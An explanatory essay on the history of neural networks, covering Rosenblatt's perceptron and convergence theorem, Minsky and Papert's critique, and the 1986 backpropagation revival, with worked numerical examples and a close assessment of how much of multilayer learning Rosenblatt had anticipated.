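# The 1980s neural network revival and the question of whether Frank Rosenblatt was vindicated

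## Rosenblatt's perceptron and why research on it faded

The perceptron is a trainable network of artificial neurons that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. He developed it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, and later at Cornell University, with support from the US Office of Naval Research. He died in a boating accident in 1971, when the approach was out of favour. Interest returned in the 1980s after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers, and such networks became the basis of deep learning. Any judgement of whether their success proved Rosenblatt right, and how much of it he had anticipated, has to start from the perceptron itself, because many later writers use the word for something much smaller than what he studied.

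### How a perceptron works

Rosenblatt wanted to explain the brain. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) took what he called the "connectionist" position, that the brain stores memories as changed pathways between cells rather than as coded pictures of what it has seen. He assumed that the most important of these pathways are largely random at birth, so he looked for a network that could learn without an exact wiring plan. Four years later, Rosenblatt (1962) gave the fullest account of the theory in his book *Principles of Neurodynamics*, where he insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model".

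The simplest perceptron has three types of unit. Sensory units (S-units) form a "retina", and each is on or off depending on the light that falls on it. Each association unit (A-unit) receives connections from some of the S-units, typically chosen at random. Some connections excite it and others inhibit it. The A-unit adds up the signals and switches on if the total reaches a fixed threshold. All the A-units feed a response unit (R-unit), which outputs +1 if the sum of its inputs is above zero and −1 if it is below.

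Every connection has a strength, which Rosenblatt called its value and which is now called its weight. In this basic design, the S-to-A weights are fixed and only the A-to-R weights change. The A-units are therefore fixed, mostly arbitrary feature detectors, and learning sets how much each one counts for or against a given answer.

Rosenblatt counted layers of units, so he called this a three-layer perceptron. In today's terms it has one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) and one layer of trained weights. He reserved "multi-layer" for networks with more than one layer of A-units. The difference in counting has caused much confusion, because readers who see the phrase "single-layer perceptron" easily picture inputs wired straight to an output, with no A-units.

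The most important training method was error correction. The trainer shows a pattern, compares the response with the required one, and changes the weights only if the response is wrong. The weight of every A-unit that was on then goes up by 1 if the answer should have been +1, or down by 1 if it should have been −1. A-units that were off keep their weights.

One of Rosenblatt's examples is small enough to work through by hand. A large figure switches on two A-units, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and a small figure switches on only the second. The perceptron must output +1 for the large figure and −1 for the small one. Both weights start at zero, and a total of zero counts as an error.

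| Figure shown | Total at the R-unit | Required answer | *w*₁, *w*₂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | −1 | 0, −1 |
| Large | −1 | +1 | 1, 0 |
| Small | 0 | −1 | 1, −1 |
| Large | 0 | +1 | 2, 0 |
| Small | 0 | −1 | 2, −1 |
| Large | 1 | +1 | no change |
| Small | −1 | −1 | no change |

Five corrections solve the problem, and the weights then stop changing. A rule that adjusted the weights at every showing, whether or not the answer was correct, would fail here because *w*₂ would keep rising with each large figure and falling with each small one.

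### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt's central mathematical result was that the error-correction rule will find A-to-R weights that sort all the patterns correctly, if such weights exist. It does so after finitely many corrections, from any starting weights and with the patterns shown in any order, provided that every pattern keeps recurring. His first proof was not rigorous, and he credited colleagues, among them H. D. Block and R. D. Joseph, with much of the final version.

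The argument compares two rates of growth. The trained weights form a vector *w* that starts at zero. The rule changes *w* only when the current total is zero or has the wrong sign, so each correction adds at most *M* to the squared length of *w*, where *M* is the largest number of A-units that any one pattern switches on. After *N* corrections, the squared length is at most *NM*. But if a solution exists, every correction has some component in the direction of that solution, so the corrections cannot cancel out, and the squared length is at least *αN*²/*n*. Here *n* is the number of patterns, and *α* is a positive constant that depends on the task and on how far the patterns share A-units. Since *N*² grows faster than *N*, the corrections must stop by the time *N* reaches *nM*/*α*. For the two figures above, this bound is ten corrections, and the rule needed five. Rosenblatt warned that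 the bound is usually a poor guide to the actual number.

The theorem applies only if a solution exists, which depends on whether the fixed A-units suit the task. Rosenblatt showed that whenever there are more patterns than A-units, some way of classifying the patterns has no solution. He responded to this limitation with a proof that a large enough set of A-units can handle any classification and a procedure for training the S-to-A connections as well, but neither changed what his hardware could do.

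### What the Mark I could do

That hardware was the Mark I perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, with 512 A-units and eight R-units. It learned to identify eight large block letters that appeared at varying places over much of its retina. It also learned all 26 letters, using five R-units as a binary code, but only with each letter in a fixed position. Rosenblatt considered this about the limit of the machine's capacity. When the experimenters tried two typefaces together, performance never rose above about 85%. On a task of that difficulty, the machine was likely to stop responding correctly to a letter if it was moved from its training position.

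Rosenblatt openly named poor generalisation to new stimuli among the main deficiencies of three-layer perceptrons, along with their inability to break a complex scene into simpler parts. They could learn a relation such as "A is above B" only by rote, one case at a time. Learning the alphabet from examples was a real achievement for a machine of about 1960, but it fell far short of what the public had been led to expect.

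### The publicity of 1958

The expectations for the perceptron came from several sources, which later accounts often treat as one. In July 1958, when the perceptron existed only as a theory and a simulation on an IBM 704 computer, the Navy presented the project to the press. The New York Times ran the story as "New Navy Device Learns By Doing" and reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to see, talk, walk, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. This forecast was a newspaper's account of what the Navy expected, though critics have quoted it against Rosenblatt ever since. A newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, went further and mentioned a Frankenstein monster in its headline.

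Rosenblatt's own forecasts were bold. That summer, in *Research Trends*, the laboratory's bulletin, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that the world was about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He thought a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He placed automatic translation of speech one stage beyond what then seemed attainable, and suggested that in the more distant future a perceptron might travel in a spacecraft as a "robot passenger" and describe what it encountered. He added that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that practical applications were not to be expected soon.

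Rosenblatt based his optimism largely on calculation. He predicted, for example, that a perceptron with 100 A-units for each of two responses would classify a new square or circle correctly with probability 0.85 after training on 100 squares and 100 circles.

By 1962 Rosenblatt was complaining that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he admitted that the early reports had lacked mathematical rigour. His complaint was fair about the headlines but less convincing about the substance, since he himself had promised a machine that would form its own concepts unaided. He quietly narrowed that promise in his 1962 book, where he wrote that elementary perceptrons sort stimuli by similarity on their own only under highly restrictive conditions. He now placed his hopes in networks with connections among the A-units.

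### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known criticism came from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Minsky had known Rosenblatt since their schooldays in the Bronx. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert asked which patterns a perceptron can recognise at all, however it is trained.

Popular accounts usually reduce their answer to exclusive-or, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the two inputs connect directly to an output unit, with weights *a* and *b*, and the unit switches on when its total input exceeds a threshold *t*. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be negative. Each input alone must switch it on, so *a* and *b* are both greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. No choice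 of weights can therefore make this unit compute exclusive-or.

A perceptron can compute exclusive-or with one extra A-unit that responds only when both inputs are on. If this unit has a weight of −2, each input has a weight of 1, and the threshold is one half, the totals for no input, one input and both inputs are 0, 1 and 0, as required. Rosenblatt's three-layer perceptron can therefore compute exclusive-or, although a network with trained weights only on its raw inputs cannot. Rosenblatt knew in 1962 that a network with S-units wired directly to the R-unit cannot represent every classification, and he left this as an exercise for the reader.

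Minsky and Papert sought a harder result, for perceptrons whose A-units could compute almost anything but could each receive input from only a limited part of the retina. One of their theorems shows that such a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Take a figure in two pieces, so long that no A-unit receives input from both ends. Suppose that a change at either end alone would join the pieces, but that both changes together would leave two pieces again. To classify these figures correctly, a perceptron must have a total below the threshold for the original figure and above it after either change alone. Because no A-unit receives input from both ends, the effects of the two changes add up. Making both changes therefore raises the total higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the two-piece figure as connected.

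This is exclusive-or again, with the ends of the figure as the two inputs, but this time the A-units do not help. Neither adding more A-units of the same kind nor training longer makes a difference. A related theorem limits how many points each A-unit takes input from, but not where they lie, which is closer to Rosenblatt's random wiring. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron that detects connectedness needs A-units that each take input from many hundreds of points. A perceptron that detects parity (whether the number of active points is odd or even) needs at least one A-unit that takes input from every point.

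None of this contradicts Rosenblatt's proof that large enough perceptrons can make any classification, since his construction gives an A-unit to every possible pattern and connects each one to the whole retina. Minsky and Papert replied that such a machine would be astronomically large. They were equally critical of the convergence theorem, because a machine with finitely many settings could find a solution by trying them all, so a guarantee of eventual success means little without a guarantee of speed. They showed that for some geometric tasks, the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. This was a good objection, and it shifted the argument from what a perceptron could do in principle to how large it would have to be and how long it would take to learn.

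Minsky and Papert proved nothing about learning in networks with more layers. In the closing chapter of *Perceptrons*, they stated their intuitive judgement that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. In a 1971 report to funders, they took a similar view of networks whose A-units are threshold units that can receive input from the whole retina, an arrangement equivalent to a modern hidden layer. They conceded that almost nothing was known about what such machines could compute, but still believed that they could do little more than the limited perceptrons of the book. Many readers did not separate this guess from the theorems. Block, who had helped with the convergence proof, objected in a review that the book dealt with a severely limited class of machines and that its title was misleading.

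### A field already in decline

According to a popular story, Minsky and Papert used their book to kill neural-network research and secure military money for the rival approach, symbolic artificial intelligence, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Papert's 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert) parodies this story as a version of Snow White. A jealous "artificial" sister wants the riches of Lord DARPA, named for the Pentagon's research agency, for herself, and sends the huntsmen Minsky and Papert to kill her "natural" sister.

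The dates do not fit the story well, because historians have found that interest and funding were already falling before the book came out. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, writes that the controversy was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s, and argues that evidence alone does not end such disputes, because allies and resources also matter. On that view, the book hastened and justified a retreat that had already begun. Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, with generally disappointing results. They reported that the machines did well on very simple problems, got rapidly worse as the tasks grew harder, and seldom improved much when they were made bigger. Minsky and Papert were hardly neutral, but the Mark I's trouble with a second typeface fits their description.

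Rosenblatt's own career supports the same conclusion. From 1961 to 1967 his group worked on Tobermory, a room-sized perceptron for speech recognition that stored 12,000 weights in magnetic cores. By the time they finished it, ordinary digital computers could simulate such a network faster than the machine could run. From 1963 he worked mainly on theories of biological memory. When *Perceptrons* appeared, he had spent about three years injecting untrained rats with brain extracts from trained ones to test whether learned behaviour would transfer. He concluded that the effect was very small if it existed at all.

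## Backpropagation and the return of neural networks in the 1980s

Rosenblatt left a reliable learning rule for one layer of weights, but nothing as reliable for the layer before it. The case for dating the decisive step to 1986 starts from that gap. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams noted that the perceptron's convergence procedure is guaranteed to learn any task that a network without hidden units can do, but that no equally powerful rule existed for networks with hidden units.

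Researchers had found partial ways around this problem. Some chose the features for the hidden units by hand. Others let the hidden units group similar inputs without a teacher, but the resulting features might not suit the task. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had a rule that trained hidden units for a task in a network called the Boltzmann machine, but its units switched on and off partly by chance, its connections had to be symmetric, and it had to settle into equilibrium in two separate phases. Backpropagation could train hidden units without these requirements. Others had found the method independently, but the field took up the 1986 version. James McClelland, the psychologist who led the book project with Rumelhart, says in Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI's rise* (2024) that backpropagation forms the basis of all the deep learning systems developed since.

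### Why threshold units had to go

Backpropagation is a way to do gradient descent, which means changing each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This requires knowing how the error responds to a small change in the weight, but with threshold units the error usually does not respond. Suppose a hidden unit has a total input of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. Raising one of its weights by 0.01 leaves the unit off, so the network's output and error stay the same, even if the change was in the right direction. The slope of a threshold function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite.

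This did not matter for Rosenblatt's A-to-R weights, because the trainer knows the R-unit's correct output, but it does matter for hidden units, whose correct outputs are unknown.

Linear units, whose output is their total input, have a usable slope, but extra layers of them add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A useful hidden unit therefore has to be smooth and nonlinear. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams mostly used the logistic function, a sigmoid that gives a unit with total input *x* the output *o* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Its slope is *o*(1 − *o*), which is largest when the output is 0.5 and close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1, so learning changes a unit's weights most when its output is near 0.5.

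Backpropagation replaced the hard threshold of earlier networks with a smooth function. Bernard Widrow, who had worked on trainable networks since about 1960, later wrote that the idea never occurred to researchers in the 1960s because they dealt almost exclusively with hard thresholds. Sejnowski told Olazaran that the two functions are very similar in overall shape, but that mathematically "it's like night to day".

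### The calculation step by step

In the forward pass, the network computes the output of each layer in turn, from the input to the final layer. The error for one training case is half the sum of (*t* − *o*)² over the output units, where *t* is the target and *o* the actual output. The backward pass then gives every unit an error signal, *δ*, which measures how quickly the error would fall if the unit's total input rose. For an output unit:

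*δ* = *o*(1 − *o*)(*t* − *o*)

The last factor is the distance from the target, and *o*(1 − *o*) is the unit's sensitivity to its input. A hidden unit has no target, but it affects the error only through the units that it feeds, so its error signal is the sum of theirs, each multiplied by the connecting weight:

*δ*ⱼ = *o*ⱼ(1 − *o*ⱼ) Σ *δ*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ

Here *w*ₖⱼ is the weight from hidden unit *j* to unit *k* in the next layer. In a deeper network, the same formula gives the signals for each earlier layer in turn, back to the input. Every weight then changes by *ηδo*, where *δ* is the receiving unit's signal, *o* is the sending unit's output, and *η* is the learning rate, a constant that sets the step size.

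In an example network, two hidden units with outputs 0.6 and 0.5 feed one output unit through weights of +1 and −1. There is no bias (a constant added to a unit's input), and the target output is 1.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total input to the output unit | 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) | 0.1 |
| Output | 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) | 0.525 |
| Output error signal | 0.525 × 0.475 × 0.475 | 0.118 |
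| Error signal, first hidden unit | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.118 × 1 | +0.028 |
| Error signal, second hidden unit | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.118 × (−1) | −0.030 |

The output is too low. The first hidden unit pushes it up, so its signal is positive and its incoming weights will change to make it more active. The second pushes the output down, so its signal is negative and its incoming weights will change to make it less active. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two output weights become 1.036 and −0.970. If a single input unit with an output of 1 feeds both hidden units, its weights to them change by +0.014 and −0.015. With the new weights, the same case gives an output of 0.536, slightly closer to the target.

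Backpropagation solves the credit-assignment problem, which is to decide how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. One could estimate the slope of the error with respect to each weight by changing that weight slightly and running the network again, but that takes a forward pass for every weight. The backward pass computes all these slopes with about as much computation as one forward pass.

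The weights had to start at small random values, because hidden units that start out identical receive the same error signals and stay identical. Learning went much faster when each weight change included a large fraction, typically 0.9, of the previous change, which damped oscillation.

Backpropagation has no equivalent of Rosenblatt's convergence theorem. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the error, but it can stop at a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error further even though a different setting of the weights would give a lower one. In a network with linear outputs and no hidden units, the error plotted against the weights forms a bowl with a single bottom. That guarantee is lost when hidden units are added, so researchers had to find out by experiment whether the method worked in practice.

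### The experiments of 1986

Rumelhart and colleagues began with exclusive-or. A network with one hidden unit and direct connections from input to output solved it after 558 passes through the four cases. The hidden unit came on when neither input was on and switched the output off, roughly the reverse of the textbook solution. In hundreds of runs, some with two hidden units and no direct connections, the network got stuck only twice. In one of those two runs, its output was still 0.5 for two of the four cases after 6,587 passes.

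A network with four hidden units learned four-input parity after 2,825 passes through the 16 cases. In the trained network, the number of hidden units that came on equalled the number of inputs that were off. This is the recoding that parity requires, and nobody had designed it. For the task of deciding whether a string of six bits is symmetrical about its centre, backpropagation found a solution with two hidden units that was neater than any the experimenters had thought of.

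Another task, taken from Minsky and Papert's book, was to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, at any position and in four orientations. Comparing pairs of squares cannot separate the two shapes, so a perceptron needs A-units that look at three or more squares. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave each hidden unit a three-by-three patch of squares and made all the hidden units share the same weights. The network learned the task in 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns. This was a good result on a problem the critics had chosen, but the network did not have to learn to ignore position, because the shared weights built that in.

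The networks did worse on binary addition. With two hidden units, the fewest that can add two-bit numbers, about half the runs ended in a local minimum in which the network gave 3 + 3 as 4. Adding one more hidden unit prevented this. Extra hidden units also sped up learning in virtually all the simulations. Exclusive-or took about 245 presentations on average with two hidden units and about 120 with 32.

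Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams concluded that their method led to solutions "in virtually every case" and that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge. The first claim was too strong, given the failures on addition, and it covered only small problems. They admitted that in most of the experiments they had trained the network on every possible case, which left no new cases to test it on, and that on small problems it sometimes found solutions that did not generalise. In one experiment, they trained a network with feedback connections on 20 of 25 letter-and-number sequences. It completed four of the other five correctly, and all five when they repeated the run from different starting weights.

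### NETtalk

A year later, *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described a much larger test of generalisation, using a network called NETtalk. The network took in seven letters at a time and had to produce the phoneme (speech sound) for the middle one, with the others as context. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, with 18,629 adjustable weights and biases, compared with seven in the exclusive-or network.

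The first training text was a transcript of 1,024 words of a first-grade child's conversation. After 50 passes, the network produced the correct phoneme 95% of the time. On the next 439 words from the same child, which were not used in training, it was correct 78% of the time. The output, played through a speech synthesiser, sounded like babbling at first, then like made-up words, and was understandable after ten passes.

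Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks on the 1,000 most common English words, many of which have irregular spellings. A network with no hidden units levelled off at 82% accuracy, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. Without further training, the larger network scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words. It could hardly have done this by memorization, since Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the standard network stored about 80,000 bits, compared with nearly two million for the dictionary's pronunciations.

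The difference between 82% and 98% is the clearest measurement from the period of how much trained hidden units helped on a realistic task. But the comparison was with a network that had no hidden units, so it does not show how much better trained units were than Rosenblatt's fixed, randomly connected ones.

DECtalk, a commercial program of the time that used a pronunciation dictionary and hand-written rules, performed better than NETtalk. Enthusiasts replied that DECtalk had taken about 15 years to develop and NETtalk only a summer, but Dennis Klatt, whose research DECtalk was based on, said the part NETtalk imitated had taken only three years. Sejnowski and Rosenberg thought NETtalk was too simple to be a good model of how people learn to read, since children can already speak before they start learning.

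### A theory of the mind and a debt to Rosenblatt

The book that introduced backpropagation to most readers was mainly about psychology. It grew out of a discussion group that Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton started in San Diego in January 1982 and expected to last six months. McClelland told Stanford Report that he "was never thinking about building an AI". The Office of Naval Research, which had also paid for the perceptron, was one of the main funders of the work.

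The group called its approach parallel distributed processing, or PDP. In the opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton argued that people constantly weigh many vague pieces of information at once. For example, a reader can identify three smudged letters, each ambiguous on its own, because only one combination makes a word. A program that works step by step slows down with every additional clue, whereas people get faster. Neurons are also far too slow to carry out the necessary steps one at a time. The chapter therefore proposed that thought arises from large numbers of simple units that excite and inhibit one another, with knowledge held in the strengths of their connections.

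On this view, behaviour can follow a rule that is not stored anywhere. The group's best-known example was a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. After training on more verbs, it added "-ed" to invented ones and began to make mistakes on irregular verbs it had previously got right, producing forms such as "camed", as young children do. Its designers fixed the coding of the sounds in advance and trained only the connections from root forms to past tenses, so the model did not need backpropagation and was closer to Rosenblatt's simple perceptron than to the networks of the backpropagation chapter.

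The PDP group honoured Rosenblatt for the general idea behind its work but did not present backpropagation as his. McClelland and colleagues credited him with the convergence procedure and with clearly stating the promise of brain-like computing. They wrote that his particular models had not lived up to all his hopes, but that his vision of the mind as a dynamic, interactive, self-organising system "lies at the core of the PDP approach". In the preface, Rumelhart and McClelland added that the idea of intelligence emerging from many simple units had "come and gone before". The backpropagation chapter discusses the perceptron and its convergence procedure without naming Rosenblatt, and takes its problem from Minsky and Papert.

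In one respect, backpropagation was further from Rosenblatt's aims than the older technique. He wanted a model of the brain, and the neural network researcher Stephen Grossberg objected that backpropagation could not be one because its error signals have to travel back through exact copies of the forward weights. Grossberg saw no plausible physical mechanism for such copies. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 to the claims about thought. They argued that anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary, because thoughts have parts that recombine. In their view, networks could not explain this ability and at best described the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

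### Minsky and Papert's reply

Minsky and Papert responded in a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, which Olazaran quotes at length. They called backpropagation "merely a particular way to compute a gradient". They wrote that everyone in the early years of cybernetics had known that hill-climbing could be used on easy problems but almost always became impractical for large ones. They considered backpropagation weaker than Rosenblatt's method in one narrow sense, because it can miss a solution that exists. They also maintained that networks with more layers would be no better at recognising connectedness.

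The evidence they favoured most was the number of trials that learning took. Four-input parity had needed 2,825 passes through 16 cases, or 45,200 trials. They argued that nobody could tell whether this was good or bad without a theory of why it took so many.

Papert took this criticism further in *One AI or Many?*, reprinted on The Daily Papert. The exclusive-or network had taken 2,232 trials to learn whether two digits differ, and he asked whether this was "Smart or stupid?" A network can learn to say yes to one-zero, or to zero-one, much more easily than it can learn both, and he and Minsky had proved that for perceptrons the extra work of combining tasks can grow without limit. He suspected that connectionism, the study of the mind through such networks, rested on "quicksand", because its toy problems came with no analysis of what would happen at realistic sizes. He also rejected the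 search, by both symbolic programmers and connectionists, for one mechanism behind all intelligence.

Papert conceded that *Perceptrons* had misled readers by suggesting that one-layer networks were the heart of connectionism, and that there had been "some hostility" behind the research. But he denied that a technical advance had revived the field. He argued that the influential demonstrations all ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970, so he looked for the cause in cultural trends, such as the prestige of biology and a taste for holistic thinking. His premise supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. If the computers of 1970 were good enough, then researchers had lacked a method, which they had by 1986.

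The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had themselves written that their procedure was subject to all the problems of hill-climbing. They had a correct and efficient way to calculate the gradient, and had shown repeatedly that it could produce useful hidden units. This was enough to refute the 1969 conjecture that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile. But they had no theory of which tasks would be feasible, and little evidence from large tasks.

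Minsky and Papert were right that a theory was missing, but they were themselves extrapolating when they expected performance to collapse with size. They based that expectation on older hill-climbing programs and on theorems about perceptrons with fixed A-units. NETtalk had more than 2,000 times as many weights as the exclusive-or network, yet it learned its first text from about 51,000 word presentations, not many more than the 45,200 trials that parity took with four inputs. Even allowing for the several letters in each word, the difficulty depended much more on the kind of task than on the size of the network. This result counted against the prediction of collapse but supported their call for a theory of tasks.

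### The rush into the field

Researchers joined the field before the theory was established. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a database of 2,740 abstracts and found, as Olazaran reports, that the field grew from about 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Conference attendance also rose, from 60 at a meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985 to 1,500 at the first international conference in San Diego in 1987 and 2,200 at its successor a year later. At a 1986 meeting in Snowbird, Utah, a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Widrow was in the audience, where nobody had recognised him, and he raised his hand to introduce himself.

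Neural networks attracted researchers for reasons other than backpropagation. Physicists had been moving into the field since before 1986, and the American Institute of Physics organised the meetings in Santa Barbara and Snowbird. In Olazaran's account, the reopened controversy led to the field's growth rather than resulting from it, because the new results made the subject respectable again and so brought in people and money.

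Funders committed to the field more cautiously than researchers did. In 1987 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, commissioned a study of neural networks, directed by Widrow, which led to a proposal for a programme of $390 million over eight years. The DARPA manager who sponsored the study called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". His superior Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, called the programme a gamble. He said it relied on a belief that large networks would perform impressively on large problems even though small networks performed only modestly on small ones, and the theory was not good enough to support that belief. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, and made comparing neural networks with symbolic AI and other established methods one of the programme's goals.

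## How much of multilayer learning Rosenblatt had by 1962

In the first theorem of *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt proved that a large enough three-layer perceptron can make any classification, including exclusive-or. He gave each pattern its own A-unit, with an excitatory connection from every S-unit that the pattern switches on, an inhibitory connection from every other S-unit, and a threshold equal to the number of excitatory connections. Only that pattern can then switch the A-unit on, and a weight of +1 or −1 from the A-unit to the R-unit gives the required answer.

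Rosenblatt considered this construction uneconomical and of little practical interest. He also showed that the chance that a perceptron of fixed size can solve a randomly chosen classification falls towards zero as the number of patterns grows. Since three layers were enough for any classification, he reasoned that more layers could not add new kinds of response and could only make learning more efficient.

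Most of the deficiencies he listed for three-layer perceptrons therefore concern the resources they required. They might need too many units and too much training, and they relied heavily on a trainer who already knew the right answers. He blamed their size largely on their inability to break a scene into parts, and their slow learning on poor generalisation. To add up a million digits, for example, a three-layer perceptron would have to represent every possible sequence of them, a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros. A machine that took one digit at a time and kept a running total would need only about 10⁸ states. When Minsky and Papert made size and learning time central to their criticism seven years later, Rosenblatt had already conceded both problems in general terms, though he lacked their proofs of how bad the problems could get.

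### Errors for the hidden units

One of Rosenblatt's remedies was to train the S-to-A connections as well. He had this idea by March 1961, when he issued a report version of the book with a section on "back-propagating error correction procedures".

Rosenblatt's difficulty was credit assignment, because "the desired state of the A-unit is unknown". He rejected searching for a set of A-unit states that permits a solution and then training each A-unit to produce its state, since the trainer would have to know the solution in advance. Instead he adopted what he called the local information rule, under which an A-unit's error can depend only on the unit's own activity and inputs, the weights of its outgoing connections, and the errors of the units those connections reach.

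He then proved that a deterministic procedure that obeys this rule can fail even when a solution exists. It fails, for example, in a network with two S-units, two A-units and two R-units, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and all weights start equal. When the first S-unit is on, the R-units must output +1 and −1; when the second is on, they must output −1 and +1. Both A-units receive the same input, so they always turn on or off together and receive the same correction. They therefore remain identical, and the network can never learn to give the two patterns opposite answers.

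The proof depends on the equal starting weights, which backpropagation avoids by starting from random ones. Rosenblatt put the randomness into the corrections instead.

### The back-propagating procedure

The procedure sends errors back to the A-units if changing the A-to-R weights does not quickly fix the response. Each A-unit then receives an error with a probability that depends on whether the unit is on and whether its weight to the R-unit has the same sign as the R-unit's error. A positive error raises the weights of all the A-unit's active incoming connections by a fixed amount, and a negative error lowers them by the same amount.

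Suppose an R-unit should have answered +1 but answered −1, so its error is positive. The table shows what happens with probabilities Rosenblatt used in his simulations, and which way backpropagation would push a hidden unit with the same weight.

| State of the A-unit | Weight to the R-unit | Rosenblatt's correction to its inputs | Direction in backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | −1 | Down, with probability *P*₁ = 0.9 | Down |
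| Off | +1 | Up, with probability *P*₂ = 0.3 | Up |
| Off | −1 | Up, with probability *P*₃ = 0.1 | Down |
| On | +1 | None | Up |

If the network has just one active A-unit with a weight of −1 and one inactive A-unit with a weight of +1, the procedure changes only the active unit's inputs in 63% of cases, both units' inputs in 27%, only the inactive unit's in 3%, and neither's in 7%.

*P*₃ pushes an inactive unit in the wrong direction for the current pattern. Rosenblatt included it because without it, some patterns might activate no A-units, and a unit that switched off early in training might stay off permanently even though the solution needed it.

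Backpropagation always gives each hidden unit a graded correction. Doubling a weight doubles the error signal passed back through it, whereas Rosenblatt's rules use only the weight's sign. An A-unit that contributed almost nothing to the error is therefore as likely to change as the one that contributed most.

Rosenblatt proved that his procedure finds a solution in finite time with probability 1. The proof assumes that a solution exists, that every pattern keeps recurring, that the A-to-R weights have fixed limits, and that all three probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. From any starting point, the random corrections will eventually produce S-to-A weights that permit a solution. There is then some chance that the A-units' responses will stay the same long enough for the ordinary error-correction rule to find the right A-to-R weights. If the responses change too soon, such S-to-A weights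 will eventually recur. The limits on the A-to-R weights keep the chance of success on each attempt from shrinking towards zero. Rosenblatt thought the result plausible without these limits but had no proof.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Rosenblatt pointed out that in a bounded system, changing every connection at random for as long as errors continued would also eventually produce a solution. Minsky and Papert's demand for a guarantee of speed applies even more strongly here than to the original convergence theorem. The case for the procedure therefore has to rest on how well it worked in practice.

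### Trained against fixed A-units

Carl Kesler, one of the project's programmers, simulated the procedure on a Burroughs 220 and an IBM 704, using the task of distinguishing horizontal from vertical bars. In one set of runs, he trained the same 20 perceptrons, each with 50 A-units and ten inputs per A-unit, under various settings of the three probabilities. In one setting, all three were zero, so the S-to-A weights stayed fixed.

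When the probabilities were high and the threshold was low, learning became unstable, and changing the S-to-A weights did more harm than good. These weights could change while the A-to-R weights were still approaching a solution that was possible with the old S-to-A weights. Kesler's program therefore always corrected the A-to-R weights first and sent an error back only if the answer was still wrong. Rosenblatt concluded that *P*₁ should generally be the largest of the three probabilities and *P*₃ the smallest.

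Kesler also tried perceptrons with only 20 A-units on a set of 40 bars, a task that many of them could not have solved with fixed S-to-A weights. With four inputs per A-unit, training those weights made little difference. Perceptrons with 50 inputs per A-unit did worse than the four-input ones when the weights were fixed, but better when they were trained. Rosenblatt thought this was because training could keep the useful inputs to an A-unit and reduce the weights of the rest to zero, which helped little when there were only four.

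Kesler compared trained hidden units with fixed, randomly connected ones, a comparison Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not make with NETtalk. His results are evidence that Rosenblatt's procedure could produce better hidden units. But they come from one simple task, and Rosenblatt deliberately used small perceptrons to show the method to its best advantage.

### Rosenblatt's algorithm and what it lacked

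Rosenblatt gave explicit rules for back-propagation, proved a theorem about them, and had Kesler run them on computers. Olazaran credits him with the term "back-propagation" and the intuitive idea, but is wrong to say that no algorithm yet existed to carry it out. Olazaran's evidence is Rosenblatt's remark that "no quantitative theory of the performance" of such systems was available. Rosenblatt was introducing the simulations, and the remark means only that nobody could calculate how well the systems would learn. In quoting it, Olazaran joins it to passages from several pages earlier and omits the rules and the theorem in between.

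In another respect, Olazaran gives Rosenblatt too much credit. He describes the idea as making a hidden unit's error proportional to the errors of the output units it feeds, but Rosenblatt's rules use only the signs of those errors.

Rosenblatt lacked a gradient. He knew that a series of purely linear units was not enough, but his procedure used threshold units and did not calculate how the error depended on each S-to-A weight. He also stated the rules only for A-units that feed R-units directly, not for networks with more layers.

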